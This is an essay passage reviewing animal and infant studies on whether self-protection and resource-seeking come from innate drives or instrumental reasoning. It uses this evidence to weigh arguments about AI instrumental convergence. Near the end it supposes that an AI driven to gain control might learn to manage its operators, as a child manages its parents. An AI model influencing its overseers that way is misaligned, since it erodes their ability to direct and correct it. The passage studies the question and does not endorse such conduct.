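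Research on bees gives another reason for caution about brain size. Bees can learn to choose a card with two shapes over a card with four, and some researchers have credited them with concepts such as "less than" and "zero". Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, reproduced this behaviour with four simulated neurons:

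1. The first neuron responds whenever the brightness below the bee changes, as it does when the bee flies over the edge of a shape.
2. The second receives a strong signal from the first and holds it for a short time, so it registers whether anything has changed recently.
3. The third receives a weak signal from the first, which builds up over many changes into a rough tally.
4. The fourth subtracts the tally from the recent signal, so its output falls as the number of shapes rises.

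The simulated bee chooses two shapes over four by leaving a card if the fourth neuron's output drops below about 0.8, and landing if it finishes looking before that happens. Given the visual input from a real bee's recorded flight, the model predicted where that bee landed and which cards it rejected. In a simulation of another experiment, the simulated bee preferred a blank card to one with two shapes, which the real bees had failed to do.

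The circuit has no concept of number, and it depends heavily on how the bee flies. The bee passes over each shape once, at a height of one or two centimetres, which turns a picture into a series of flickers that is easy to count. Vasas and Chittka expect that real bees use more than four neurons. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* points out that the researchers also tuned the connections by hand, so the model does not explain how a bee could learn the task. But they argue that if such small circuits can do so much, biologists should reconsider what bigger brains are for.

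Hossaini cites this model to support his claim that agency came before intelligence, and says that the bees' behaviour derives from "metabolic impulses". But the model has no metabolism or hunger. It is evidence that simple mechanisms can produce clever behaviour, not that agency came first.

The argument from the two drivers is more relevant to machines than the chemistry of bacteria is, because it doesn't depend on biology. Any process that keeps whatever performs best against varied obstacles should favour some planning, and that includes training a machine on varied tasks. But the skill that develops gradually is skill at reaching goals of any kind. A beaver could plan the repair of a dam with no idea that it might die, so even if a little planning is useful, the ability to foresee one's own death may not come early.

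### Shadows

Experiments that threaten insects give more direct evidence about self-protection. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive shadow stimulus express a persistent state*, Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) passed a dark paddle over fruit flies in an enclosed arena to imitate a predator overhead. The flies ran faster, hopped and sometimes froze, and repeated shadows made the response stronger. Hungry flies scattered from the food they had gathered on and did not return at once, staying away longer after more shadows.

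A simple reflex would end soon after the shadow did. The researchers could describe the results with a "leaky integrator", an internal quantity that rises with each shadow and drains away in between. In its simplest form,

x(t + 1) = k × x(t) + s(t),

where x is the level of alarm, s is 1 if a shadow passes in that second and 0 otherwise, and k is the fraction of the alarm that remains after a second. Suppose that k is 0.8 and a fly returns to its food when x falls below 0.5. One shadow raises x to 1, and the fly returns after just over three seconds. Three shadows a second apart raise x to 2.44, and it stays away for just over seven. If the shadows are ten seconds apart, the alarm has mostly drained away before the next one arrives, and three of them barely raise x above 1.1.

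The real state can last longer than it does in this example. In *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions*, Caltech's account of the work, David Anderson, who ran the laboratory, says that the state can influence a fly's behaviour for minutes after the threat has passed. The researchers call such properties "emotion primitives" and do not claim that flies feel afraid. The state makes sense as protection, because a predator that has just flown over may still be nearby. It also requires very little machinery, since an engineer could give a robot the same lasting caution with one stored number.

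### Heat, shocks and food

Avoiding harm can keep an animal from eating. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) reports how 41 bumblebees dealt with this conflict. Each bee could drink from four feeders, two of one colour and two of another. One pair always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other pair held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. After the bees had visited all the feeders at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C.

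When all the feeders held equally good sugar, heating two of them cut their share of visits from 0.5 to 0.3 in a group of ten bees. The weaker the sugar at the cool feeders, the more the bees drank at the hot ones. On average, a bee landed on a feeder without drinking 2.45 times on its first trip and 1.09 times on its last, which suggests that the bees learned to choose from a distance, using colour or position, instead of testing each feeder. The trade-off therefore drew on memory and took place in the brain. Gibbons and colleagues regard this as consistent with a capacity for pain, but not as proof of it.

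Experience can also weaken self-protection. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* describes experiments in which fruit flies received heat or electric shocks that they could not stop. The flies moved less and less, and eventually stopped trying to escape.

In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026) traced part of the circuit behind one such trade-off. They put male fruit flies in narrow lanes 12 centimetres long, with yeast at the far end and an electrified grid in the way. The grid gave a one-second, 75-volt shock every two seconds. In groups of 28 or 29, about 70 per cent of flies that had gone without food for a day crossed the grid within five minutes. Few fed flies crossed, and hungry flies also stayed back if there was no food to smell. The 70 per cent figure may be too high because the researchers excluded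 flies that sat still in the entry zone throughout.

Hunger makes certain neurons in the fly's brain more active, and they release a signalling molecule called leucokinin, which makes a second group of neurons respond more strongly to the smell of food. The second group quietens a third group that drives the fly away from shocks and has about four neurons on each side of the brain. When Bodas and colleagues silenced the third group, even fed flies went further across the grid, whether or not there was food. When they activated the leucokinin neurons in fed flies, the flies braved the shocks only when they could smell food.

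The fly's response to the same shock can therefore vary with its hunger and what it smells, so the response is more than a fixed reflex. The circuit combines signals for hunger, food and shock, and natural selection has set its connections so that the resulting behaviour usually keeps flies alive. The circuit does not need to represent the fly's survival to do this. A robot could weigh a low battery against a collision warning in much the same way, if its designer or its training had set the weights.

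None of these experiments tests whether insects reason that they must survive to achieve other goals, because the heat and shocks hurt immediately and the shadow resembles a predator.

Flies also trade safety for mating. In *Mating proximity blinds threat perception*, Cazalé-Debat, Scheunemann and colleagues (2024) passed a shadow over male fruit flies soon after courtship began, after two minutes or after four, with about fifty males at each stage. Early on, the males stopped courting and ran or froze. The later the shadow came, the less it disturbed them, and males that were already mating ignored it completely. These results fit better with survival as a means to reproduction than as an overriding goal, since a fly that put survival first should stay equally wary throughout courtship. The fly doesn't have to know this, because dopamine builds up in his brain as courtship advances and dampens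 the visual pathway that detects the threat.

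## Rodents

Mice, like flies, run from shadows. Experiments since 2013 make it unlikely that mice flee threats from above because of experience, or because they have some idea of what a predator would do to them. Either explanation would be plausible because a mouse has a far larger brain than a fly and learns a great deal during its life.

### A dark disc overhead

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box about half a metre square, with a computer screen for a ceiling and a covered nest in one corner. After ten minutes of plain grey, a black disc appeared above the mouse and grew to ten times its width in a quarter of a second, much like a diving hawk. The disc reappeared fifteen times, with half a second between appearances. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest and the rest froze. Three started running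 within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing.

The mice came from a laboratory supplier and reacted the first time they saw the disc, so they had not learned the response from encounters with hawks. The response was also selective. No mouse ran within a second of seeing a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank or a disc that darkened without growing, although some ran later. No mouse ran from a black disc growing on a screen under the floor, and a disc that grew at a tenth of the most effective speed was also ineffective. Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, says that the mouse's bird detector is really a detector of dark blobs that expand in the upper part of its view. Such blobs, like the molecules that attract *E. coli*, usually occurred with something that mattered to the animal's ancestors.

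This detector is in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that receives signals directly from the eyes. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, tested 58 male mice that had never seen the disc. Of these, 44 bolted within about 0.15 seconds and then froze for about half a minute. The other 14 froze without running. The researchers traced two pathways out of the colliculus, one that produces running followed by freezing and one that produces freezing alone. When they blocked the output of the neurons that feed both pathways, the mice ran more slowly and froze less.

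Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) report in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* that whether a mouse runs, and how fast, depends on neurons in a nearby region, the dorsal periaqueductal grey. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a smaller role. Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014) found in *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses* that the visual cortex affects how strongly the colliculus responds to a looming shape, but not how selectively.

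Even closely related species can respond differently to the same disc. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compared laboratory-born mice from two species of American deer mice, one native to dense vegetation and the other to open fields. A disc of medium contrast made 24 of 25 mice of the dense-vegetation species run, but only 6 of 28 of the open-field species, which tended to freeze instead. The colliculus was active in both species, and the difference arose in the periaqueductal grey. Stimulating neurons there made only the dense-vegetation species speed up, and suppressing them made that species as slow to escape as the other.

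Natural selection is the obvious explanation for an inherited difference that fits the two habitats so well. A running mouse is probably easier to spot in an open field, although the experiment did not test whether freezing helps mice survive there.

### What experience changes

The response still needs some experience to develop normally. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura tested mice of different ages and kept some of them in the dark for a week (*Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 2022). Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues varied whether mice lived alone and whether they had learned to ignore the disc (*Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, 2022).

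| Mice | Share of trials on which they fled |
|---|---|
| Narushima and colleagues: 21 days old | 18% |
| 28 days old | 66% |
| 28 days old, after a week in a lit isolation box | 54% |
| 28 days old, after a week in a dark isolation box | 22% |
| Lenzi and colleagues: housed in a group | 58% |
| Housed alone for two to seven days | 95% |
| Housed alone, then trained to ignore the disc | 3% |

Neither group of mice had seen the disc before, so the mice from the lit box could not have learned that discs were dangerous. They fled more often because they had been able to see while in the box. The mice from the dark box froze more often, which suggests that they noticed the threat but responded differently.

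Lenzi and colleagues trained mice to ignore the disc by showing it 24 times, once every 40 seconds, starting with a faint disc and gradually increasing the contrast. The mice still ignored it two weeks later, but they fled from a loud noise as readily as untrained mice did. Repetition alone does not explain the effect, because mice that had fled from the full-strength disc three times just before the training still fled on 13 of 18 trials after it.

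Here experience removed a self-protective response that the mouse already had, but experience can also strengthen one. *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* describes mice that began to escape from a threat at a greater distance after a foot shock they could not avoid. In both experiments learning adjusted an existing response, and neither shows a mouse working out that it should stay alive.

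### Hoarding

Stamm's *Hoarding* reviews experiments on how rats collect food. In the usual test, a narrow alley leads from the rat's home cage to a bin of pellets. The rat can enter the alley for a limited time each day, often half an hour. The experimenter then counts the pellets it has brought home and returns them to the bin. Most rats spend several days exploring or trying to escape, then abruptly start hoarding. Some bring back as many as 120 pellets in half an hour.

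Rats hoard food even when they have just eaten. Experimenters usually feed them right before the test, because a hungry rat stops to eat its first few pellets and hoards less. Rats that have been on limited rations start hoarding sooner and collect more, and a constant supply of food sharply reduces hoarding after a few days. Rats also hoard more in the cold. Thirsty rats carry home wet cotton pellets, but the rats in one experiment collected about two and a half times as many food pellets as wet ones. Rats ignore wooden blocks that look and smell like food.

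Rats very rarely stop hoarding altogether, even though the experimenter takes the hoard away after each session, so most of it never feeds them. This suggests that they are not planning for the winter, although a rat that could plan might hoard in much the same way. Heredity also affects hoarding. In tests at Caltech, one inbred strain collected a median of 47 pellets per session and another only 7. With a pile of food always in the cage, rats of the first strain were still hoarding after 16 days, while those of the second had almost stopped by the fifth day.

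Stamm concludes that rats have an unlearned drive to hoard, although learning affects how they express it. They hoard only about a tenth as much in an unfamiliar cage, for example. He reports that rats can start hoarding without first going short of food, but he doesn't describe the experiments that showed this, and limited rations were common in the tests he discusses. The evidence that hoarding can begin without scarcity is therefore weaker than the evidence that scarcity strengthens hoarding.

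The drive is also narrower than the general resource-seeking that Bostrom predicts. The rats in these tests collected food and water, which their bodies needed, and a separate drive for each would be enough to explain this behavior.

### Rats without a cortex

Researchers can also test whether a behaviour depends on planning by removing the part of the brain that seems most important for planning. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, rats that have lost almost all of their neocortex still feed, groom, swim and fight, though often at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Whishaw and Kolb (1985), in *The Mating Movements of Male Decorticate Rats*, found that males without a cortex mate fairly normally in many respects, but their success depends heavily on the female controlling the approach.

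These results suggest that rats can perform many survival behaviours without elaborate planning. They don't prove that the behaviours are innate, because a rat without a cortex can still learn. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment in which Oakley removed 98.8 per cent of the neocortex from a group of rats. These rats needed no more trials than normal rats to complete the first stage of training on a task with a food reward. Byrnes also counts several structures outside the cortex, including the striatum and cerebellum, as part of the brain's learning system.

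Conversely, an apparently unlearned drive can depend on the cortex. Stamm reports that small lesions along the midline of the cortex, averaging 13 per cent of its surface, reduced hoarding by 73 per cent in 15 rats. Lesions of the same size on the sides of the cortex made no appreciable difference in 8 others. The rats with midline damage still fetched each pellet at normal speed, in about seven seconds, but they took only a few and ate them. So we can't reliably tell whether an animal learned a behaviour from which part of the brain the behaviour depends on.

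### One general drive or many specific ones

Byrnes and Cannell agree that rodents avoid birdlike shadows mostly because of innate knowledge, but they disagree about how much other animal behaviour has a similar source. Their reference to newborn rodents isn't quite right, because mice are born with their eyes closed, and Narushima and colleagues found that 11 of 12 mice did not run from the disc even at 16 days old.

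Byrnes thinks the cortex and some related structures form a general learning system, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, which includes the superior colliculus, contain many small circuits specified by the genome. Some of these circuits control behaviour directly, and others supply the learning system with rewards. He therefore expects a long list of specific innate drives.

Cannell expects a much shorter list. He thinks animals learn mainly by using a model of the world to plan, and that their plans aim by default at gaining information and empowerment, meaning control over their future options. Innate knowledge helps an animal at first, but it matters less as brains grow and learn for longer. Cannell estimates that a human brain performs about 10^25 operations while learning and a cat's about 10^21, so he expects humans to rely much less on innate knowledge than cats do. He accepts that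 rats can do a lot without a cortex and have many motor skills at birth.

If he is right, small-brained animals are unlikely to have a general drive to keep options open. Even his theory therefore gives only limited support to the argument from animals, which depends on such a drive appearing early.

*The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* says that domesticated rats begin to play-fight, by wrestling and boxing, at about 17 days old and continue until sexual maturity. Byrnes thinks play-fighting is practice for real fights. The benefit comes too late for a young animal to learn of it by trial and error, and he doubts that a baby animal reasons about what it will need as an adult, so he concludes that the desire to play-fight is innate.

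Cannell replies with an example from his own home, where a young dog and a young cat have invented several games. In the main one, the dog chases the cat and tries to pin it down. At first the cat was as likely as the dog to attack, but it learned that it nearly always lost when they wrestled. It now runs to places from which it can jump onto a table or couch, and it ambushes the dog only when it is safe or can easily escape. A pinned cat has very few options. Cannell argues that a general dislike of losing options explains this behavior more simply than a separate innate drive to avoid each way of being trapped.

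This explains well how the cat plays, but Byrnes objects that it doesn't explain why the animals play at all when they could ignore each other and rest. He adds that animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight, and that each species has its own signals for play, such as a dog's bow.

Research on rats gives Byrnes some support. According to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, rats don't need a cortex to show the usual changes in play with age or to perform the full range of moves. They do need it to adjust their play to what their partner does and who the partner is. This is consistent with an innate desire to play that learning modifies. Cannell's cat could have learned to avoid the wrestling in a similar way. The evidence is not decisive, because other parts of the rat's brain could still be learning what is worth doing.

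### Bats that cannot fly yet

Byrnes's other example is newborn bats, which constantly flap their wings though they are too young to fly, while human babies don't flap their arms. Flapping is equally useless to both at that age, so he asks how a general drive could lead bats but not babies to practise it.

Cannell answers that bats flap and babies flail mostly because their arms differ. A bat's long arms suit flapping and a baby's short ones suit flailing, so an agent learning to control each body would discover different movements. He allows that bats may also have some wiring that biases them toward flapping. Byrnes assumes bats would flap even if they grew up away from other bats, but says he hasn't checked.

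The example reflects a dispute about what an animal would have to know to tell whether something is empowering. Byrnes imagines deciding in the morning whether to pocket a set of lock picks. In a city they might get him through a locked door or get him arrested, but on a remote mountain they would just be extra weight. He can't tell whether they are empowering unless he knows where he will be in the afternoon, and a newborn animal knows far less about its future than he does.

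Cannell replies that this requirement is too strict. An animal estimates its options from its current situation and knowledge, without being omniscient. The cat in his example can enter a room, see the dog and prefer a route that leaves several ways out. Over time, the cat's brain learns to assign a low value to being pinned and to the situations that lead to it.

In response, Byrnes separates the question of whether an action is empowering from the question of whether the animal has come to treat it as empowering. Only the second can explain behaviour that comes from a general drive for empowerment. For example, flapping will eventually help a bat fly, but that cannot motivate a newborn unless something in its brain already links flapping with future options. Byrnes suspects that Cannell sometimes answers the first question when he needs to answer the second.

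Byrnes is right about the distinction, and the definition of empowerment makes the problem worse for Cannell. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. A bat that can flap has that option even while it hangs still, just as the agent on the five-by-five grid keeps its options by staying at the centre. A drive for empowerment would make the bat practise only if the bat somehow expected practice to improve its control. Cannell can appeal to curiosity, which he also considers a basic drive. Byrnes accepts that curiosity might explain an occasional flap but thinks bats flap too much for it to be the whole explanation.

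The deer mice are harder to explain by a general drive. Both species saw the same disc in the same arena, with the same shelter, yet they behaved differently. Cannell could attribute this difference to innate knowledge, as he does with shadows in general, but then the general drive would no longer explain the behaviour.

Byrnes admits that one can describe a set of innate fears as approximating a drive for empowerment, but he sees little point, because one can equally well describe them as approximating reproductive success. He also warns that approximations fail in unfamiliar surroundings. The mice in Yilmaz and Meister's box, for example, ran from a harmless picture.

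Byrnes and Cannell disagree partly about how much of the behaviour empowerment explains. Byrnes worries that they both think it explains some but not all of it. Byrnes's account fits the rodent evidence better, but Cannell's theory is mainly about animals with bigger brains, so its failure to explain much about mice is not a strong objection to it.

### A robot with a separate charger program

Cannell classes innate behaviour as knowledge present in the learning system at birth. Byrnes thinks much of it comes from parts of the brain separate from that system, and he illustrates this with a robot. Its main program learns from reward and plans with a model of the world, while separate firmware monitors the battery. When the battery is almost empty, the firmware shuts off the main program and drives the robot to the charging station to recharge.

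The robot seeks energy and avoids running out of charge, so it has a drive for self-preservation, but the drive involves no instrumental reasoning. The drive would be the same whether the main program's goal was to clean floors or play chess, because the firmware doesn't use that goal.

The firmware may even prevent the main program from learning to preserve itself. If the robot always gets to the charger in time, its battery never goes flat, and the main program has no bad result to learn from. Similarly, a mouse that flees by reflex from the first hawk it sees stays alive, but the hawk never gets close enough for the mouse to learn from the encounter.

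Byrnes says that the robot is not a good model of the brain, and the mice that learned to ignore the disc show one reason why. Experience changes their escape circuit, while his robot's firmware never changes. But selection had to shape the mouse's circuit, just as someone had to write the firmware. Whether innate knowledge is inside the learning system, as Cannell thinks, or outside it, the animal did not get it by learning what was useful for its goals.

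If rodents flee from shadows and hoard food because of innate drives, their behavior shows what selection can produce. Selection among machines might produce similar drives, but the rodents' behavior does not show that a machine trained to sort parcels would learn to protect itself. Evidence for that would have to come from an animal that learned to value its safety because safety helped it reach its other goals. Cannell's cat comes closer than any of the rodents because it learned which positions to avoid, but it may have disliked being held down from the start.

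## Infants and young children

Human infants are better subjects than rodents for studying learned self-protection. They can do very little at birth, spend years learning the rest, and start to avoid some dangers long before they can reason about survival.

### The visual cliff

In 1959 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built the visual cliff, a glass-topped table, at Cornell University. A patterned surface lies just under the glass on one half and far below it on the other, so a baby sees a drop but cannot fall. They placed 36 crawling infants, aged 6 to 14 months, on a board across the middle while the babies' mothers called to them. Nine never left the board, according to Academy 4SC's *Visual Cliff Experiment*. Of the 27 who did, only three crawled onto the deep side.

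Gibson and Walk also tested rats raised in the dark, which consistently kept to the shallow side, according to Feminist Voices' *Eleanor J Gibson*. *The "Visual Cliff"*, the researchers' 1960 article in Scientific American, says in its summary that every species tested by then seemed able to see and avoid a sharp drop as soon as it could move about. But a baby has to crawl to take part in this test, so the result can't show what babies do before they have had any practice.

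Later researchers got round this by lowering younger babies towards the glass. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. They put out their hands to meet the shallow side but not the deep side, so they could evidently see the difference, yet they landed on the deep side quite happily. Mothers report that babies who have just started crawling will go straight over the edge of a bed, but avoid it two to four weeks later.

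Experience of moving about seems to cause the change. In one experiment, researchers randomly chose some of a group of babies who could not crawl to drive a small powered cart by pulling a joystick. When the researchers later lowered all the babies to the glass, heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides among the drivers than among the others. *Early Experience and Emotional Development* describes an infant with an orthopaedic handicap who showed no wariness of heights while the child had no experience of moving around.

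Babies don't seem to learn to avoid heights by falling. Anderson and colleagues report that the link between the two is weak or absent. Their explanation is that babies who move themselves learn to balance by using the flow of scenery at the edges of their vision. At a drop-off the nearest surfaces are far away, so the flow almost stops and the baby feels unsteady. In the cart experiment, driving increased the heart's response to the deep side only to the extent that it also made babies sway more when the walls around them moved.

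If this is right, fear of heights, Byrnes's example of an innate drive, is a poor example for humans. The innate part may be only a dislike of losing one's balance, which a cliff does not trigger until the baby has been moving about for a few weeks. A robot with a balance sensor and a rule against wobbling might come to avoid cliffs in the same indirect way.

### Real drop-offs

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, doubts that babies fear heights at all. One of her objections concerns the glass that covers the drop in visual-cliff experiments. In a well-known study, none of the 17 babies crossed the glass when their mothers made a fearful face. But 11 of them went past the edge before turning back, and would have fallen without the glass.

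In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) tested babies on a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres, with an adult alongside to catch them. The researchers first measured the largest drop each baby could manage by crawling or walking. Then the baby's mother either encouraged it to come down or told it not to.

| Infants | Average practice | Largest manageable drop, on average | At 90 cm |
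|---|---|---|---|
| 11 crawlers aged 12 months | 4.3 months of crawling | 12 cm | Rarely crawled off |
| 10 new walkers aged 12 months | 1.4 months of walking | 5.4 cm | Walked off on 45% of trials when encouraged and 30% when discouraged |
| 9 walkers aged 18 months | 5.4 months of walking | 16.1 cm | Rarely walked off |

The new walkers had been crawling for about three and a half months, nearly as long as the crawlers had, but that experience didn't help them once they stood up. They probably weren't relying on the adult to catch them, because babies tested repeatedly over several months become more cautious. The 18-month-olds often found another way down, such as sitting or going backwards, without their mothers suggesting it.

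Babies go through this learning process separately for sitting, crawling, cruising (walking while holding on to furniture) and walking. Adolph argues in The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015) that a general fear of heights would not produce four learning curves. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* proposes that babies learn what their bodies can do on a given surface, which requires no fear.

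Anderson and colleagues have some evidence that babies feel uneasy near a drop. Experienced crawlers stiffen and resist when someone pushes them towards the deep side of the visual cliff, and babies look distressed from about 11 months. Karasik and colleagues also mention a study in which new walkers were no more willing than experienced crawlers to cross the visual cliff, which is hard to reconcile with the results on real drops. Some babies may well feel uneasy at an edge, but the unease doesn't protect them much if they still walk off a 90-centimetre cliff on nearly half of trials.

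Toddlers also seem to ignore how bad a fall would be. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Kretch and Adolph in which toddlers decided whether to cross a bridge. They responded to the chance of falling off, but not to the height of the drop. This suggests they were avoiding a failed crossing more than an injury, and a toddler might turn back from a wall for much the same reason.

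Babies can take the depth of a fall into account in other settings. *Dangerous Ground* found that one-year-olds were sensitive to danger in other characters' actions after watching films of a ball that broke into more pieces when it fell into a deeper trench. But they may have learned only from the films that deeper falls do more damage.

The evidence for innate fears of particular animals is also disputed. Hoehl and colleagues, in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, report that infants' pupils widen more at spiders and snakes than at flowers and fish, and think an evolved mechanism is responsible. In a commentary, Denzer (2018) objects that they offer no zoological or fossil evidence that these animals threatened early humans, and questions whether wider pupils indicate fear. LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in Infancy*, reject the traditional view that snakes, spiders, heights and strangers are the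 first things babies fear. Even if Hoehl and colleagues are right, wider pupils do not show that infants act to protect themselves.

### Understanding death

An agent needs some idea of what its death would mean before it can conclude that it must survive to reach its goals. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* lists seven parts of the scientific concept of death. The relevant ones here are that the dead can no longer do anything, that they don't come back, that death applies to oneself, and that certain things cause it.

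Children come to understand death over several years. Those under three don't understand that it is irreversible, according to National Geographic's *When Do Kids Understand Death?* (2013). *Development of Children's Understanding of Death* tested 92 British schoolchildren and found that the four- and five-year-olds understood irreversibility and had begun to grasp that death stops the body from working. In *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, Liu and Liu (2024) interviewed 114 Chinese children aged five and six, who also had a concept of death but acquired its parts in a certain order and understood some better than others. The review *Children's understanding of death* (1984) concludes that most healthy children in modern urban societies come to understand between the ages of five and seven that death is irreversible, ends all functions and happens to everyone.

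Most of these studies rely on interviews, and children may understand more than they can put into words. Even so, babies avoid drops about three years before most children seem to know that death is final. Their caution is very unlikely to be a subgoal they reached by reasoning about the consequences of dying.

A toddler who doesn't understand death could still reason about pain. Cannell argues that avoiding death is mostly a learned instrumental goal, since nobody is born with a concept of death. Byrnes largely accepts this and suggests bodily injury as a better example of something people innately avoid. He notes that people dislike pain from the start, but may also avoid an injury for instrumental reasons, such as having a big game on Sunday. The ages at which children come to understand death are consistent with both arguments. The bridge experiment gives little sign that toddlers avoid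 injury for instrumental reasons, since a child thinking about injury should care how far it might fall.

### Toys and savings

Babies seek resources from birth. A hungry newborn turns towards the breast, sucks and cries, all without learning that food is useful.

Toddlers also commonly fight over toys before their second birthday, but children usually don't begin to save things they will need later until they are between about three and five. A similar gap separates avoiding drops from understanding death. A toddler who grabs a toy truck generally wants to play with it now, and the fight doesn't show that the child sees the truck as a means to anything else. Bostrom's agent, by contrast, gathers resources because they will help it achieve another goal.

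Saving requires some ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, which babies acquire gradually. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, a researcher hid an object in one place and then moved it to another while the baby watched. After a three-second delay, 76 per cent of babies with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a baby walker searched in the right place, compared with 13 per cent of babies of the same age who could not move about.

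A four-year-old who sets something aside for tomorrow may well be treating it as a means to an end. This would support the claim that instrumental resource-seeking does not require adult intelligence. But a four-year-old can talk, follow explanations and imagine tomorrow, so the example doesn't show that much simpler agents would do the same.

### Control for its own sake

If Cannell is right that people have a general drive for empowerment, babies should enjoy controlling things even when they gain nothing else from it. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that they do. One of the researchers is Alison Gopnik, a UC Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn about causes.

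In a 1970s experiment, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to move it, and they varied their kicks as they watched the effects. In related experiments, babies kept producing an effect after they had stopped looking at it, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when they caused the effect, but not when it happened independently of them. A more recent study found that babies alternate between kicking and lying still, which gives them less movement to watch but shows them more clearly what their kicks do.

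In the simplest version, kicking always moves the mobile and lying still always stops it, so the baby has one bit of empowerment over it. If the mobile moves by itself, the baby has none.

Yiu and colleagues connect this with learning about causes. On the account of causation they favour, X causes Y if changing X would change Y. A child who looks for actions that reliably make a difference will therefore discover causes, and knowing more causes gives the child more control. They cite an experiment in which two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. The children then pushed the car themselves to get the light. When the car had moved on its own instead, the children looked towards the light but didn't try to produce it.

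To test the idea more directly, Yiu and colleagues showed three machines to 80 children aged five to ten. Each machine had three slots and turned one star into another. In the first machine, the size of the slot determined the size of the new star. The second made stars of the same size whichever slot the child used, and the third made stars of random sizes. If only the choice of slot counts, the first machine offers log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment and the other two offer none.

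Of the children, 49 per cent chose the first machine and 20 per cent the random one when asked which they would keep for work, to make new things. For play, their choices were spread about evenly over the three machines, with 31 per cent choosing the first. Adults preferred the first machine for both work and play, but less strongly for play.

This result fits poorly with the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which says that organisms with no specific goal act as if to maximise empowerment. Play comes close to that condition, yet the children preferred the empowering machine when they had a job to do. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially drawn to new information, or that their answers may just be noisier than adults'.

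Yiu and colleagues also cite studies in which empowerment describes how adults and children explore video games. In one, people tended to make objects that would help them make more objects. Cannell, who uses such games as evidence, acknowledges that data from some other games fit a drive for information better. Overall, the research supports the claim that babies and children like having control, but not that this motive outweighs their others.

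### From limbs to parents

Cannell bases a theory of social life on this taste for control. Babies begin by learning to control their own limbs. He argues that this learning process cannot distinguish the position of an arm from the beliefs of a parent, because both are hidden facts that affect what the baby can do. Parents greatly affect a baby's surroundings, so children learn to understand and influence their parents. In his view, the desire for social status develops from this and is not innate.

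Byrnes objects that babies can't work out what will empower them. He thinks they have innate urges to grasp, stand and walk before they have any reason to believe these skills will be useful. His evidence includes newborns gripping whatever touches their palm, the stepping movements they make long before they can walk, and the delight of a baby standing up for the first time. He also imagines two learning machines with identical bodies. Both get a reward for empowerment, but the second gets an extra reward for a few skills that suit its body, such as standing. He expects the second to learn faster and more reliably, and concludes that evolution should have favoured the same arrangement in babies.

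Cannell accepts that there may be some innate bias towards standing, but he says that people clearly learn to stand and walk, and that this takes longer than a rat's whole life. He exaggerates the time, since rats often live for two years and many babies walk at one. The experiments on drop-offs do support him on the importance of learning. A newborn's stepping reflex shows that some of the movement is built in, but not that the baby wants to walk.

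Byrnes's point about calculation is stronger over long timescales than short ones. A baby can discover within minutes that kicking moves a mobile, and Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may just look for correlations between actions and results instead of calculating empowerment. But a baby can't learn from such correlations that standing will be useful next year. A drive for control could explain why babies play with whatever responds to them, and innate urges could explain why they all work hard at the same few skills.

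The new walkers show that a general drive for control doesn't protect against dangers one fails to foresee. The agent on the five-by-five grid avoided the pit because it predicted that the pit would end its options. A baby that doesn't realise it will fall has no such reason to stop, however much it likes being in control.

Byrnes argues that some people care about status much more than others, partly because of their genes, which would be odd if they all wanted it only because it is useful. Cannell replies that genes could affect status-seeking indirectly, for example by making some children more curious about the world and less interested in control. Either account could explain such differences. The mobile experiments don't show which is right, because a baby who enjoys moving a toy may or may not go on to care what others think.

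Cannell thinks a capable artificial learner would need something like curiosity or a drive for empowerment. If status-seeking grows out of that drive, such a machine might learn to manage its operators much as a child learns to manage its parents. If Byrnes is right instead, a machine would not seek status for its own sake unless its designers built in something like the human social instincts, though it could still work out that influence is useful.

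### Evolved brains and watchful adults

Even when babies learn to protect themselves, they learn with brains that evolution has shaped. They dislike pain without any training, and perhaps losing their balance too. A robot's learning program has no equivalent of these dislikes unless a designer supplies it or training produces it. Children's learning is therefore weaker evidence about machines than it would be if children started from nothing.

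Adults also help keep children alive by feeding them, keeping them warm and protecting them from danger. Gibson and Walk opened their 1960 article, which Nautilus quotes, by observing that babies are notoriously prone to falls and depend on crib panels, stair gates and watchful adults. A baby can therefore survive with very little self-preservation, much as a thermostat can, and its survival is weak evidence of how well an unattended agent would cope. This protection also keeps babies from learning about some dangers firsthand, such as falling down stairs.

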